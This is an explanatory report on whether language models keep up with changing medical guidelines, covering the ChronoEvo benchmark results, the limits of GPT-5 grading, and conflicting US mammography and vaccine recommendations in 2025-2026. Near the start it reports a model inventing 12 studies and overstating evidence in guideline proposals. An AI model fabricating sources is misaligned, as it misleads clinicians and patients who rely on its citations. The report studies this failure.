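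Many of the wrong predictions were premature. Both models tended to overstate evidence. For example, they proposed fully replacing the standard chemotherapy with a newer drug combination, whereas the panel kept both as options. They also presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as standard care in a German guideline. Premature advice, like outdated advice, could harm a patient, and a search that favours recent pages may make such advice more likely.

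OpenAI's model also invented 12 studies and took the wrong data from real ones 15 times. It quoted 11 of 13 trial results correctly in the first half of its proposal but only 5 of 13 in the second. Gemini was more accurate, with 20 of 23 correct. About a fifth of each model's sources were news reports. Of the 26 publications the panel had newly cited, OpenAI's model found three and Gemini found one.

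The models had much less trouble reading a single study. When Knauer and colleagues named a trial and asked for its main details, the best model scored 99.2%. They struggled more to choose among studies and combine them, which is also where a guideline panel uses most of its judgement. A missed change is therefore not always a mistake, since it could be reasonable for a model to repeat the existing recommendation until the panel decides.

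The researchers also had the two models check 28 recently updated Onkopedia guidelines for errors. The models found several clinically important ones, including invalid scoring formulas and incorrect staging definitions. A chatbot that retrieves the latest version of such a guideline and follows it exactly would repeat its errors, so developers may need to check the stored text as well as its date.

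## Recognising a guideline revision without fully applying it

After the right passage is retrieved, a model still has to apply every relevant part of it in its advice. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* tests this step separately from retrieval. Zeng and colleagues, at the University of Minnesota, gave models an old recommendation together with text from the guideline that revised it.

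### From guideline versions to single revisions

The researchers started with 3,411 series of guideline versions assembled by Guan and colleagues. An older document in a series may be a summary or a guideline on a related subject rather than a direct predecessor of the newer one. So GPT-5 sorted the pairs, and the team kept only those with explicit evidence that the later document revised or replaced the earlier one. This left 1,266 direct revisions, 379 of which had usable full text for both versions.

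GPT-5 then compared the two texts in each pair and listed the recommendations whose clinical content had changed, ignoring new wording and extra detail. It found 1,849 candidates. In a separate pass, it checked whether each version supported the recommendation attributed to it, whether the two recommendations concerned the same clinical matter, and whether the change was real and clinically important. The 1,709 revisions that passed every check make up the ChronoEvo benchmark. They come from 308 guideline updates and fall into 12 types.

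| Type of revision | What changed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The guideline gained a recommendation | 541 |
| Diagnosis | Criteria, tests or diagnostic strategy | 177 |
| Procedure | When or how to carry out a procedure | 164 |
| Dose or schedule | Amount, frequency, duration or timing | 152 |
| Strength or certainty | How firmly the guideline gives the advice | 149 |
| Threshold | The cutoff for a decision | 116 |
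| Wider population | More people qualify | 104 |
| Monitoring | Follow-up or surveillance | 76 |
| Removal | The guideline withdrew advice without a substitute | 75 |
| Replacement | Different advice on the same matter | 73 |
| Narrower population | Fewer people qualify | 65 |
| Other | Any other clinical change | 17 |

Nearly a third of ChronoEvo's revisions are additions. TempoMed-Bench has few or none of these because its strict rule required an old and a new answer to the same clinical decision. ChronoEvo therefore covers more of the changes guideline panels make, but many of its revisions replaced no earlier advice that a model could repeat.

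### Three conditions and five judgements

The team ran Qwen3-4B on all 1,709 revisions under three conditions. With no text, the model received only the clinical topic and had to give the current recommendation from memory. With the old text only, it also received the earlier recommendation and its year. With both old and new text, it received all of this plus supporting passages from the new guideline, and the prompt asked it to update the earlier recommendation "directly and concisely". The model never saw the reference recommendation, the version of the new advice that GPT-5 had extracted for grading.

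GPT-5 graded each answer on five yes-or-no criteria. An answer recognised the revision if it reflected the direction or meaning of the change, and was clinically correct if it was consistent with the new recommendation. It fully incorporated the revision if it included every clinically important part, such as the eligible patients, dose, threshold and strength of the advice. The other two criteria were whether the answer wrongly kept superseded advice and whether it combined incompatible parts of the old and new recommendations.

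Zeng and colleagues report these judgements only for the answers written with both texts, so their scores do not show how much the new text improved the model's advice. They do report a rougher measure, the revision gain:

gain = F1(answer, new recommendation) − F1(old recommendation, new recommendation)

Here, F1 measures how many words two texts share. If the old recommendation has an F1 of 0.40 with the new one and the model's answer has an F1 of 0.70 with the new one, the gain is 0.30. Qwen3-4B's average gain was 0.276, and the gain was positive for 90.2% of the revisions. The model used the new text, but shared words are weak evidence of good advice, since an answer can match nearly every word and still get the dose wrong.

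A fourth condition, with only the new text, would have shown whether the old recommendation in the prompt keeps a model from fully applying the new one. Two of the researchers, Zeng and Zhang (2026), found such an effect with patient records in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*. When they kept an intensive-care patient's current evidence fixed and raised the earlier estimate of risk from 10% to 90%, the models' new estimates rose by 26.2 percentage points. Some rise is reasonable because an earlier assessment can contain real information, but a superseded recommendation should not influence a model's answer about what the current guideline advises.

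### An eligibility condition for rectal cancer

Zeng and colleagues give no complete example, but Guan and colleagues publish a suitable pair of recommendations on watch-and-wait for rectal cancer, from the Spanish guideline series behind ChronoEvo. In *SEOM-GEMCAD-TTD clinical guidelines for localized rectal cancer (2021)*, Capdevila, Gómez and colleagues (2022) note that 40% of patients who keep a continuous bowel after surgery report a significant loss of quality of life. They still reserved watch-and-wait mainly for trials, because no randomised trial had confirmed its long-term results. Under the 2025 version, doctors should offer it to patients with a "well-documented" clinical complete response.

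A clinical complete response means that a doctor can feel no tumour, see none through an endoscope and find none on scans. According to *Shared Decision Making in the Treatment of Rectal Cancer*, 25–50% of patients may reach this point if they have both chemotherapy and chemoradiotherapy before any surgery.

Suppose a model answers that watch-and-wait is no longer just for trials, and that doctors should now offer it as an alternative to surgery after initial treatment. This answer recognises the revision and gets its direction right, but omits the condition that the patient must have had a complete response. It would therefore also offer watch-and-wait to patients who still have a visible tumour, so it fails on full incorporation and surely on clinical correctness too. The condition matters because the approach carries some risk even for patients who meet it. *Modern Approaches to Rectal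 Cancer* cites an international database of more than 1,000 such patients, in which the tumour grew back locally within two years in 25.2%, although surgery was still possible for most of them.

Other incomplete answers would be less dangerous. If the model required a complete response but left out "well-documented", graders might disagree about whether the answer was wrong or just imprecise. If it recommended watch-and-wait for these patients only within a trial, it would be keeping a restriction from 2021.

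### Results from 14 models

Qwen3-4B recognised 90.8% of the revisions and gave clinically correct advice for 80.2%, but it fully incorporated only 58.5%. The researchers focus on the gap between recognition and full incorporation, which was 32.3 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and appeared in all 14 models they tested. The table shows eight of these models. Its last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of recognised revisions that each model fully incorporated, assuming that every answer that fully incorporated a revision also recognised it.

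| Model | Recognised (%) | Clinically correct (%) | Fully incorporated (%) | Gap (points) | Fully incorporated, of those recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 | 36.7 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 | 34.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 | 32.3 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 | 30.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 55.1 | 37.4 | 59.6 |
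| MedGemma-27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 | 33.7 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 89.2 | 75.9 | 21.3 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 | 20.1 | 79.5 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on recognition, clinical correctness and full incorporation, but left out or changed part of more than a fifth of the revisions. MedGemma-27B, which Google trained for medicine, fully incorporated 60.4% of them, between two general models of similar size, Mistral-Small-24B (57.7%) and Qwen3-32B (63.2%).

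Within each model family, larger models usually scored higher without significantly narrowing the gap between recognition and full incorporation. From Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B, full incorporation rose by 4.7 points and recognition by 3.2, so the gap shrank by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval from a reduction of 3.9 to an increase of 0.8). The gap shrank by 2.2 points from Llama-3.1-8B to the 70-billion-parameter version, also not a significant change. The larger of two Mistral models had a slightly wider gap.

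The gap between recognition and full incorporation is an awkward measure of progress because it doesn't change if both improve equally, and it can even widen while a model's advice gets better. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to fully incorporate 20.5% of the revisions it recognised, compared with 35.6% for Qwen3-4B, and its rate of clinically incorrect answers was 8.4%, compared with 19.8%. More capable models appear to apply revisions better, though the improvement from size alone is modest.

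Full incorporation is difficult partly because an answer must include every component of the new recommendation. If a recommendation had five parts and a model included each one 90% of the time, independently, its answer would be complete only 59% of the time. At 95% per part, it would be complete 77% of the time. Qwen3-4B's results fit this pattern, as an increase of one standard deviation in the length of the new recommendation roughly halved the odds of full incorporation (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.57).

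### More omissions than old advice

Qwen3-4B's answer was incomplete for about 709 of the 1,709 revisions. Only 5.9% of all its answers, or about 101, wrongly kept superseded advice. GPT-5 also marked 4.5% of the answers as mixing incompatible parts of the old and new recommendations. Even if no answer had both problems, old content would account for at most about a quarter of the incomplete answers.

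The rest were mainly omissions and mistakes in stating the new advice. Common errors included leaving out a minor detail, leaving out a qualifier that changes the meaning, misstating how strong the recommendation is, applying only part of the change, and naming the wrong group of patients. Checking a medical chatbot by searching its answers for old doses and withdrawn drugs would therefore miss most of these errors.

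Replacements had the lowest rate of full incorporation. Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of the 73 replacements but fully incorporated 41.1%, compared with 72.0% of removals. Removals are probably easier because the model only has to report that the guideline withdrew the advice, whereas a replacement often has its own doses and conditions. But the differences across all 12 types of revision were not statistically significant (P = 0.068), and only the difference between replacements and removals remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

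Qwen3-4B kept superseded advice most often when the revision had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%), widened the eligible population (10.6%) or narrowed it (9.2%). The rate for additions was 3.0%. After adjusting for length, similarity of wording and years between versions, Zeng and colleagues found that the odds of keeping superseded advice were 4.4 times as high for changes in strength as for additions, 3.6 times as high for wider populations, 3.5 times for narrower ones and 2.6 times for changes in procedure.

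These ratios partly reflect the choice of additions as the baseline, because a guideline that adds a recommendation usually leaves little old advice to keep. The counts are also small, with the 10.7% representing about 16 answers and the 9.2% only six. Still, the result is plausible, since a change from "should" to "may", or from one age limit to another, leaves most of the old sentence true, and a model revising that sentence can easily leave the wrong word in place.

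### Telling the model to prefer new evidence

A simple explanation for incomplete answers is that the model gives the old recommendation too much weight. To test this, the researchers ran Qwen3-4B again with the same texts and a stronger instruction to prioritise the new evidence over conflicting or outdated advice.

| Qwen3-4B's answers | Standard prompt (%) | Prompt to prefer new evidence (%) | Change in points (95% interval) |
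|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically correct | 80.2 | 82.6 | +2.4 (+0.7 to +4.0) |
| Fully incorporated | 58.5 | 59.3 | +0.8 (−1.1 to +2.7) |
| Kept outdated content | 5.9 | 4.3 | −1.6 (−2.6 to −0.6) |
| Mixed old and new | 4.5 | 2.7 | −1.8 (−2.7 to −0.9) |

With the instruction, the model kept less outdated content, as intended, and about 40 more of its answers were clinically correct. A developer could add the instruction with almost no effort. However, the model fully incorporated revisions about as often as before, and the researchers conclude that giving new evidence too little priority does not fully explain the gap.

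That conclusion is right, but the experiment could hardly have shown a large improvement. Old content affected so few answers that eliminating it would have raised full incorporation by at most about 10 points. The instruction reduced the two kinds of old content by 3.4 points in total, so this reduction could be expected to raise full incorporation by at most 3.4 points. The interval does not rule out most of that rise.

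The prompt did not address the more common problem, which is that a model can prefer the new text and still leave out a condition. Reminding such a model to prefer the new text does not help. An instruction to list the patients, threshold, dose, timing and strength before writing the recommendation would target omissions directly, but Zeng and colleagues did not test one. They tried their revised prompt only on Qwen3-4B, with its step-by-step reasoning mode turned off. A larger model, or the same one with reasoning turned on, might respond differently.

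### Two surgeons check the grades

An orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon independently graded 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's judgements, then settled disagreements by discussion. Of these, 250 came from the main analysis. The team chose the other 50 to include more replacements and certain other types, so the totals do not estimate the rate for all of ChronoEvo.

The surgeons judged that 277 answers (92.3%) recognised the revision, 156 (52.0%) fully incorporated it and 238 (79.3%) were clinically correct. GPT-5 graded the same answers more leniently, counting 57.3% as fully incorporating the revision, so its grading, if anything, slightly overstates the models' performance. It agreed with the surgeons' final verdict on full incorporation 85.3% of the time, close to the 88.0% agreement between the surgeons before discussion.

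The surgeons found 144 of the 300 answers incomplete. Of these, 61 (42.4%) were also clinically wrong, and the other 83 were consistent with the new guideline. Only one other answer was clinically wrong, so checking for completeness would have caught 61 of the 62 wrong answers. However, more than half of the answers it flagged would have been clinically acceptable.

### GPT-5 as both builder and grader

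GPT-5 selected the guideline pairs, extracted the revisions, verified them and graded the answers. If it misread a guideline during extraction, it could easily have made the same mistake during verification, and a model that followed the guideline correctly would then have lost marks. The verification pass rejected only 140 of the 1,849 candidates (7.6%), which could mean either that the extraction was good or that both passes missed the same errors.

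The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol regrade all of Qwen3-4B's answers. It agreed with GPT-5 on full incorporation for 88.5% of them and found a gap of 31.4 points, almost the same as the original 32.3. The gap is therefore not an artefact of using one particular grader. But Sol and the surgeons graded against the same extracted recommendations, so neither check would reliably reveal errors in the benchmark itself. Because Sol regraded no other model's answers, the lead of the GPT-5.6 models over the others rests largely on grades from GPT-5, an earlier model from the same company.

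The length of the guidelines may have caused errors, because GPT-5 read only the first 120,000 characters of each document, or about 20,000 English words. If an older guideline gave a recommendation after that point, GPT-5 could have mistaken the same advice in the newer version for an addition.

The reference recommendations may also contain details missing from the passages in the prompt. The verification pass checked that the new guideline supported each recommendation, but none of its five criteria required the passages to contain the whole recommendation. If an age limit appeared only elsewhere in the guideline, a model could not have included it unless it had learned it in training. To measure the effect, clinicians could write the best possible answers from the passages alone and have them graded in the same way. If 90% of their answers were complete, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.9%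 would be about 12 points below the practical maximum instead of 22.

Independent clinicians could resolve most of these doubts by comparing a random sample of the 1,709 revisions with the original guidelines. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their clinical check was not exhaustive, and they plan to release the benchmark publicly when a journal publishes the paper.

### Complete answers and safe advice

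Full incorporation is a stricter standard than safe advice. The prompt asked for a concise recommendation, but the grader penalised omissions. Gemma-3-12B had the highest clinical correctness of the 11 open models (86.0%) but the third-lowest full incorporation (55.1%). Someone who wanted the fewest wrong answers would choose it over Qwen3-4B, although Qwen3-4B gave complete answers more often.

The rate of clinically incorrect answers is a better guide to the risk to patients than the rate of incomplete answers. It was well below the incomplete rate for both models, at 19.8% for Qwen3-4B and 8.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These error rates are still high for models that had the relevant passages, correctly dated, in their prompts and only had to update one recommendation.

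A missing detail can be harmless for most patients and serious for a few. If a model gives the current ceftriaxone dose for gonorrhoea but omits the larger dose for heavier people, most patients will still get the right treatment, while someone who weighs 160 kg will get half the recommended dose. ChronoEvo's questions call for a general recommendation and describe no patient, so the answer has to include every condition that might matter.

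A good answer about a particular patient could leave out the conditions that don't apply. The model would then have to work out which ones do, which may be harder than repeating the whole recommendation. In the neurology study by Masanneck and colleagues, GPT-4o with stored guidelines answered fewer patient cases correctly than direct questions. Researchers could compare the two tasks on guideline changes by describing two patients for each ChronoEvo revision, one who meets the new condition and one who doesn't, and counting how often a model recommends the right treatment for both.

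## Breast screening and childhood vaccines, where authorities disagree about what is current

TempoMed-Bench and ChronoEvo treat one recommendation as current and an earlier one as superseded. That works when one body revises its own guideline and no other body disagrees. In the United States, however, several authorities give conflicting advice on breast screening and childhood vaccines, and an older recommendation sometimes becomes current again.

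### The starting age for mammograms

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of independent experts, grades preventive care for people without symptoms. Since 2002 it has twice changed its advice on when women at average risk should start routine mammograms. The table shows how four versions of that advice apply to women of different ages.

| Version | Woman of 42 | Woman of 60 | Woman of 78 |
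|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Every one to two years | Every one to two years | Every one to two years |
| 2009 | Individual decision | Every two years | Not enough evidence |
| 2016 | Individual decision | Every two years | Not enough evidence |
| 2024 | Every two years | Every two years | Not enough evidence |

The USPSTF's 2024 *Final Recommendation Statement* recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. A model that still gave the 2002 advice would therefore be right again to tell the woman of 42 to start screening, after 15 years in which that advice was out of date. It would still be wrong to tell the woman of 78 that the Task Force recommends screening for her. It might also suggest yearly mammograms, which the 2002 version allowed but the 2024 version does not recommend.

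This makes "start at 40" a poor test of whether a model has learned the revision, because the answer could come from text written in 2002. Questions about the screening interval or the upper age limit would test this better.

The 2016 advice is also easy to misdescribe. Oncology Nursing News' *USPSTF Recommends Women Begin Undergoing Mammograms at 40 Years Old* gives its starting age as 50. But the Task Force explains in its own announcement, reproduced in Book (2024), that it had previously advised women in their 40s to decide individually. A model that tells a 42-year-old woman to weigh the benefits and harms with her doctor is repeating the 2016 advice, and a grader who looks only for "50" would miss it.

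Medical bodies disagree about when women should start having mammograms and how often they should have them. The American College of Radiology recommends yearly mammograms from age 40. The American Cancer Society's 2015 guideline recommends them yearly from 45 to 54, with the choice of starting at 40, and allows a two-year interval from 55. England's national programme invites women every three years from 50 until they turn 71. None of these recommendations is an old version of another. The bodies draw on many of the same trials but differ in how they weigh the deaths that screening prevents against its false alarms and unnecessary treatment.

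### ChatGPT's answers in 2023

In an early test published in *Radiology* in 2023, Haver and colleagues asked ChatGPT 25 common questions about breast cancer prevention and screening. According to Physician's Weekly's *ChatGPT Mostly Accurate for Breast Cancer Prevention, Screening Questions* (2023), breast radiologists judged 22 of the answers (88%) appropriate and one inappropriate. The other two were unreliable because ChatGPT's replies varied considerably when the researchers repeated the question.

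The inappropriate answer was about when to schedule a mammogram around a COVID-19 vaccination. Health Imaging's *ChatGPT offers 'pretty amazing' recommendations on breast cancer screening* describes it as outdated. Radiologists had at first suggested waiting four to six weeks after the injection, because the vaccine can make lymph nodes in the armpit swell and look suspicious on a scan. They dropped that advice in February 2022. If this version of ChatGPT had the September 2021 cutoff that Chen and colleagues give for GPT-3.5, its training text is very unlikely to have included the change.

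An omission may matter more than this error. Haver, in University of Maryland, Baltimore's *ChatGPT Could Help Answer Health Questions, Per Study*, notes that ChatGPT gave only the American Cancer Society's screening recommendations and did not mention that the Task Force's differed. At the time, the society recommended yearly mammograms for a woman of 46, while the Task Force left the decision to her. The radiologists still counted the screening advice as appropriate, so a chatbot can score 88% without telling users that the authorities disagree.

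Diagnostic Imaging's *Can ChatGPT Provide Appropriate Information on Mammography* reports that the researchers used the version available in February 2023, over a year before the Task Force lowered its starting age. Their results therefore provide no evidence about how a current model handles the 2024 change. A new test could ask about women aged 42 and 78 and record which body and year, if any, the model names.

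### How the childhood vaccine schedule changed

Unlike the mammography advice, the US childhood vaccine schedule changed several times within about a year, and a court then suspended most of the changes.

The CDC has published a childhood immunization schedule every year since 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) describes how the agency used to update it after votes by the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts. The CDC recommends some vaccines for all children and others only for children at high risk. It leaves a third group to "shared clinical decision-making", in which a parent and clinician decide for each child. When the CDC recommends a vaccine routinely, the default is to give it unless there is a medical reason not to, whereas shared decision-making has no default.

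On 27 May 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. The agency withdrew the recommendation for pregnant women and changed the one for children to shared decision-making, without consulting ACIP, its vaccine advisory panel. In June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the panel and began appointing new ones. The new panel voted in September to make COVID-19 vaccination an individual decision. In December it did the same for hepatitis B vaccination of babies whose mothers test negative for the virus, ending a recommendation from 1991 to vaccinate all newborns.

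The largest change came on 5 January 2026, when the CDC's acting director approved a new schedule without an ACIP vote. It reduced routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11. But the Congressional Research Service notes that no vaccine left the schedule entirely, and that RSV protection only changed category, since the CDC still recommended it for the same babies. A test that treated the RSV recommendation as withdrawn would mark a correct answer wrong.

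The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and other medical groups were already suing the government, and on 16 March a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the new schedule. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026) found that the government had probably broken the law by bypassing ACIP and by appointing new members without the usual screening. The ruling is preliminary and concerns procedure. It does not settle which schedule is medically better, although Murphy found the medical groups' evidence of a risk to public health more convincing than the evidence against it. The CDC removed the January schedule from its website on the day of the ruling, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians.

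The Congressional Research Service reports that the ruling returned the schedule to its May 2025 version. This leaves some doubt about COVID-19 vaccines, because Kennedy issued his order late that month. In *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the government lists 13 of 15 ACIP appointments, the January schedule, and the votes from three ACIP meetings as suspended by the court, but does not list the May order.

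### The position in December 2026

President Trump's executive order of 10 August 2026, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026), repeats the January categories. It also advises giving the measles, mumps and rubella vaccines as separate injections once single vaccines are available in the United States. The order directs agencies to advance these recommendations only as far as the law allows, and it does not lift the court's suspension.

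The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) publishes its own schedule. *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026) tells parents that the academy bases the schedule on continuing review of the latest research. Consultant360 lists the vaccines that the academy still recommends routinely despite the January changes. The table compares the advice on five of them.

| Vaccine | CDC, January 2025 | CDC, January 2026 (suspended), and White House, August 2026 | AAP |
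|---|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus | All children | Shared decision | All children |
| Influenza | All children | Shared decision | All children |
| Hepatitis A | All children | High-risk children; shared decision for others | All children |
| Hepatitis B | All children | High-risk children; shared decision for others | All children |
| Meningococcal ACWY | All children | High-risk children; shared decision for others | All children |

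For these vaccines, the schedule the court restored matches the CDC's January 2025 advice and the AAP's. The main conflict in December 2026 is therefore between the White House on one side and the restored CDC schedule and the AAP on the other.

The lawsuit continues. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that appeal judges in October questioned the legal basis for suspending the ACIP appointments. The government has appealed only that part of the ruling, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, which relays a Guardian report, and Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a newsletter post sympathetic to the White House order. If so, a government victory on appeal would not by itself bring back the January schedule. In California, a group of states is also challenging the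 vaccine cuts. Berg's (2026) *Feds Say States Lack Standing To Sue Over HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that the government asked the judge in October to dismiss that case.

Meanwhile, ACIP cannot vote. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that Kennedy has not seated replacements, and Jaxen says the next meeting is scheduled for February 2027. Some new products therefore have no ACIP recommendation, including an mRNA flu vaccine that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in August for people aged 50 and over.

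No published study appears to have tested which childhood schedule chatbots give. The answers may depend heavily on when a model's training text ends. Text ending in February 2026 would include the January schedule as the CDC's latest advice, but not the court order that suspended it a few weeks later.

Web search could also mislead a model. HealthDay's *Fewer Newborns Are Getting The Hepatitis B Shot At Birth* (30 November 2026) reports that when a mother tests negative for hepatitis B, families "are told to decide case by ...". That advice comes from the December 2025 vote, which the court suspended in March. The article mentions the court's ruling a few lines later, but only in connection with the January schedule. A system that retrieved just the passage on newborns would find suspended advice stated in the present tense on a page only days old.

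Mistakes about this dose could be serious. Without prompt protection, a baby who catches the virus at birth has a 90% risk of lifelong infection. Researchers estimate that more than 640 babies a year are born to infected mothers who have not been tested. The article reports that the share of newborns vaccinated within a day of birth fell from about 80% in 2020–2022 to 65.6% by June 2026. The decline began in mid-2023, so the ACIP vote cannot be its only cause.

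### Rules for choosing between authorities

Suppose a parent in the United States asks in December 2026 whether a two-month-old should have the rotavirus vaccine. A developer could have the model follow the newest official text. This is simple to check and does not require the developer to overrule a public body on medicine. Official recommendations also affect insurance coverage and who may give vaccines, because many federal and state laws on these matters refer to the CDC or ACIP.

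But the newest official text is the White House order, which makes rotavirus vaccination a shared decision, while the CDC schedule in force is more than a year older and recommends the vaccine for every child. It would be better to follow the newest text *in force*, but the model would then need to know about court rulings and appeals as well as publication dates, and models already use dates poorly. The rule also doesn't settle what to recommend about the new flu vaccine, and a model using it would follow an official recommendation that later trials reverse.

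A model that followed the strongest evidence would avoid some of these problems, because it would keep giving a well-supported recommendation even if a government changed that recommendation for poor reasons or by an improper process. The Congressional Research Service found that the assessment behind the January schedule contained limited U.S. evidence on the vaccines affected by the changes and almost nothing about the U.S. health system. That is a reason to give the new schedule less weight than its date alone would suggest.

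However, language models don't assess evidence reliably, as the overstated findings and invented studies in the test by Knauer and colleagues showed. Evidence also doesn't always determine the recommendation. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had similar amounts of rotavirus disease before vaccination but adopted different vaccine policies. Similarly, two panels can agree on how much mammography benefits women in their 40s and still disagree about whether that benefit justifies the false alarms.

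Local guidance can account for these differences. A woman in England needs to know when the national programme will invite her for screening, and a parent needs to know which vaccines are available and which ones a school requires. HealthDay's *Federal Judge Pauses Kennedy's Changes to Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) quotes the AAP's president advising parents who have questions to talk to their paediatrician, who also knows the child's medical history.

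In the United States, though, knowing the user's country is not enough to tell which authority applies. Maine's health agency, Maine CDC, tells clinicians in its *Maine Childhood Immunization Recommendations* to follow the AAP, but the White House order advises states to reconsider their school requirements in light of its own list. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) notes that the order's practical effect will depend on how each state responds. A model would need to know the user's state as well as the country, and users rarely mention either. Telling users to ask a clinician also doesn't help those who have no doctor, or who are asking because their doctor's advice seems outdated.

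The model could instead describe the disagreement and give the name and date of each recommendation. Parents could then see why two websites conflict and check whether anything has changed since. This would also avoid presenting the question as settled while a court ruling is pending.

Listing every position can make a lopsided dispute look even. More than 200 organisations, including the American Medical Association, said they would keep following the AAP's schedule, and the American Academy of Family Physicians reports that no medical organisation endorsed the January version. A parent who reads only that "authorities disagree" might reasonably put off a vaccine. The list can also become outdated, since an accurate summary from March 2026 would lack the August order.

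A model can give a recommendation alongside the dates. Public Health Communications Collaborative's *What to Know About Changes to Federal Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) explains that a judge put the changes on hold and warns that the dispute may last, but still tells readers to use the AAP's schedule. For the rotavirus question, a model could answer that the AAP and the CDC schedule in force both recommend the vaccine for all infants without a medical reason to avoid it. It could add that an August 2026 White House order leaves the decision to parents and clinicians, and that the baby's doctor should confirm the timing. This gives the parent a default without hiding the dispute. It works less well for the 42-year-old woman, because no single position on mammograms has similar support. The model would do better to explain what the bodies weigh differently and ask what matters to her.

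### When a slow model gives better advice

A model that never learned the January 2026 schedule would have kept recommending the rotavirus vaccine for all infants. This advice would have conflicted with the CDC's for ten weeks but never with the AAP's. A model trained on decades of text that supports a practice may keep recommending it after a sudden, poorly argued revision. That can be the better outcome, as it was when Australian and New Zealand intensive-care units did not adopt tight blood-sugar control.

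The protection is accidental, because the same model would also fail to adopt a good revision. It would keep recommending 250 mg of ceftriaxone for gonorrhoea for the same reason it kept recommending the rotavirus vaccine. Suppose, for illustration, that one revision in 20 is a mistake. A model that adopts none of them avoids one bad recommendation but misses 19 good ones. That is worthwhile only if the bad one would do more than 19 times as much harm as missing an average good one.

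Deliberately delaying a contested revision would be easier to defend than being slow to learn about it. A developer could wait a few weeks before adopting the revision, to see whether professional societies accept it or a court suspends it, and tell users in the meantime that it exists. The societies' opposition to the January schedule was clear well before the ruling. The same delay would be dangerous after a safety warning or a drug withdrawal, so the developer would have to decide in advance which kinds of change the model adopts immediately.
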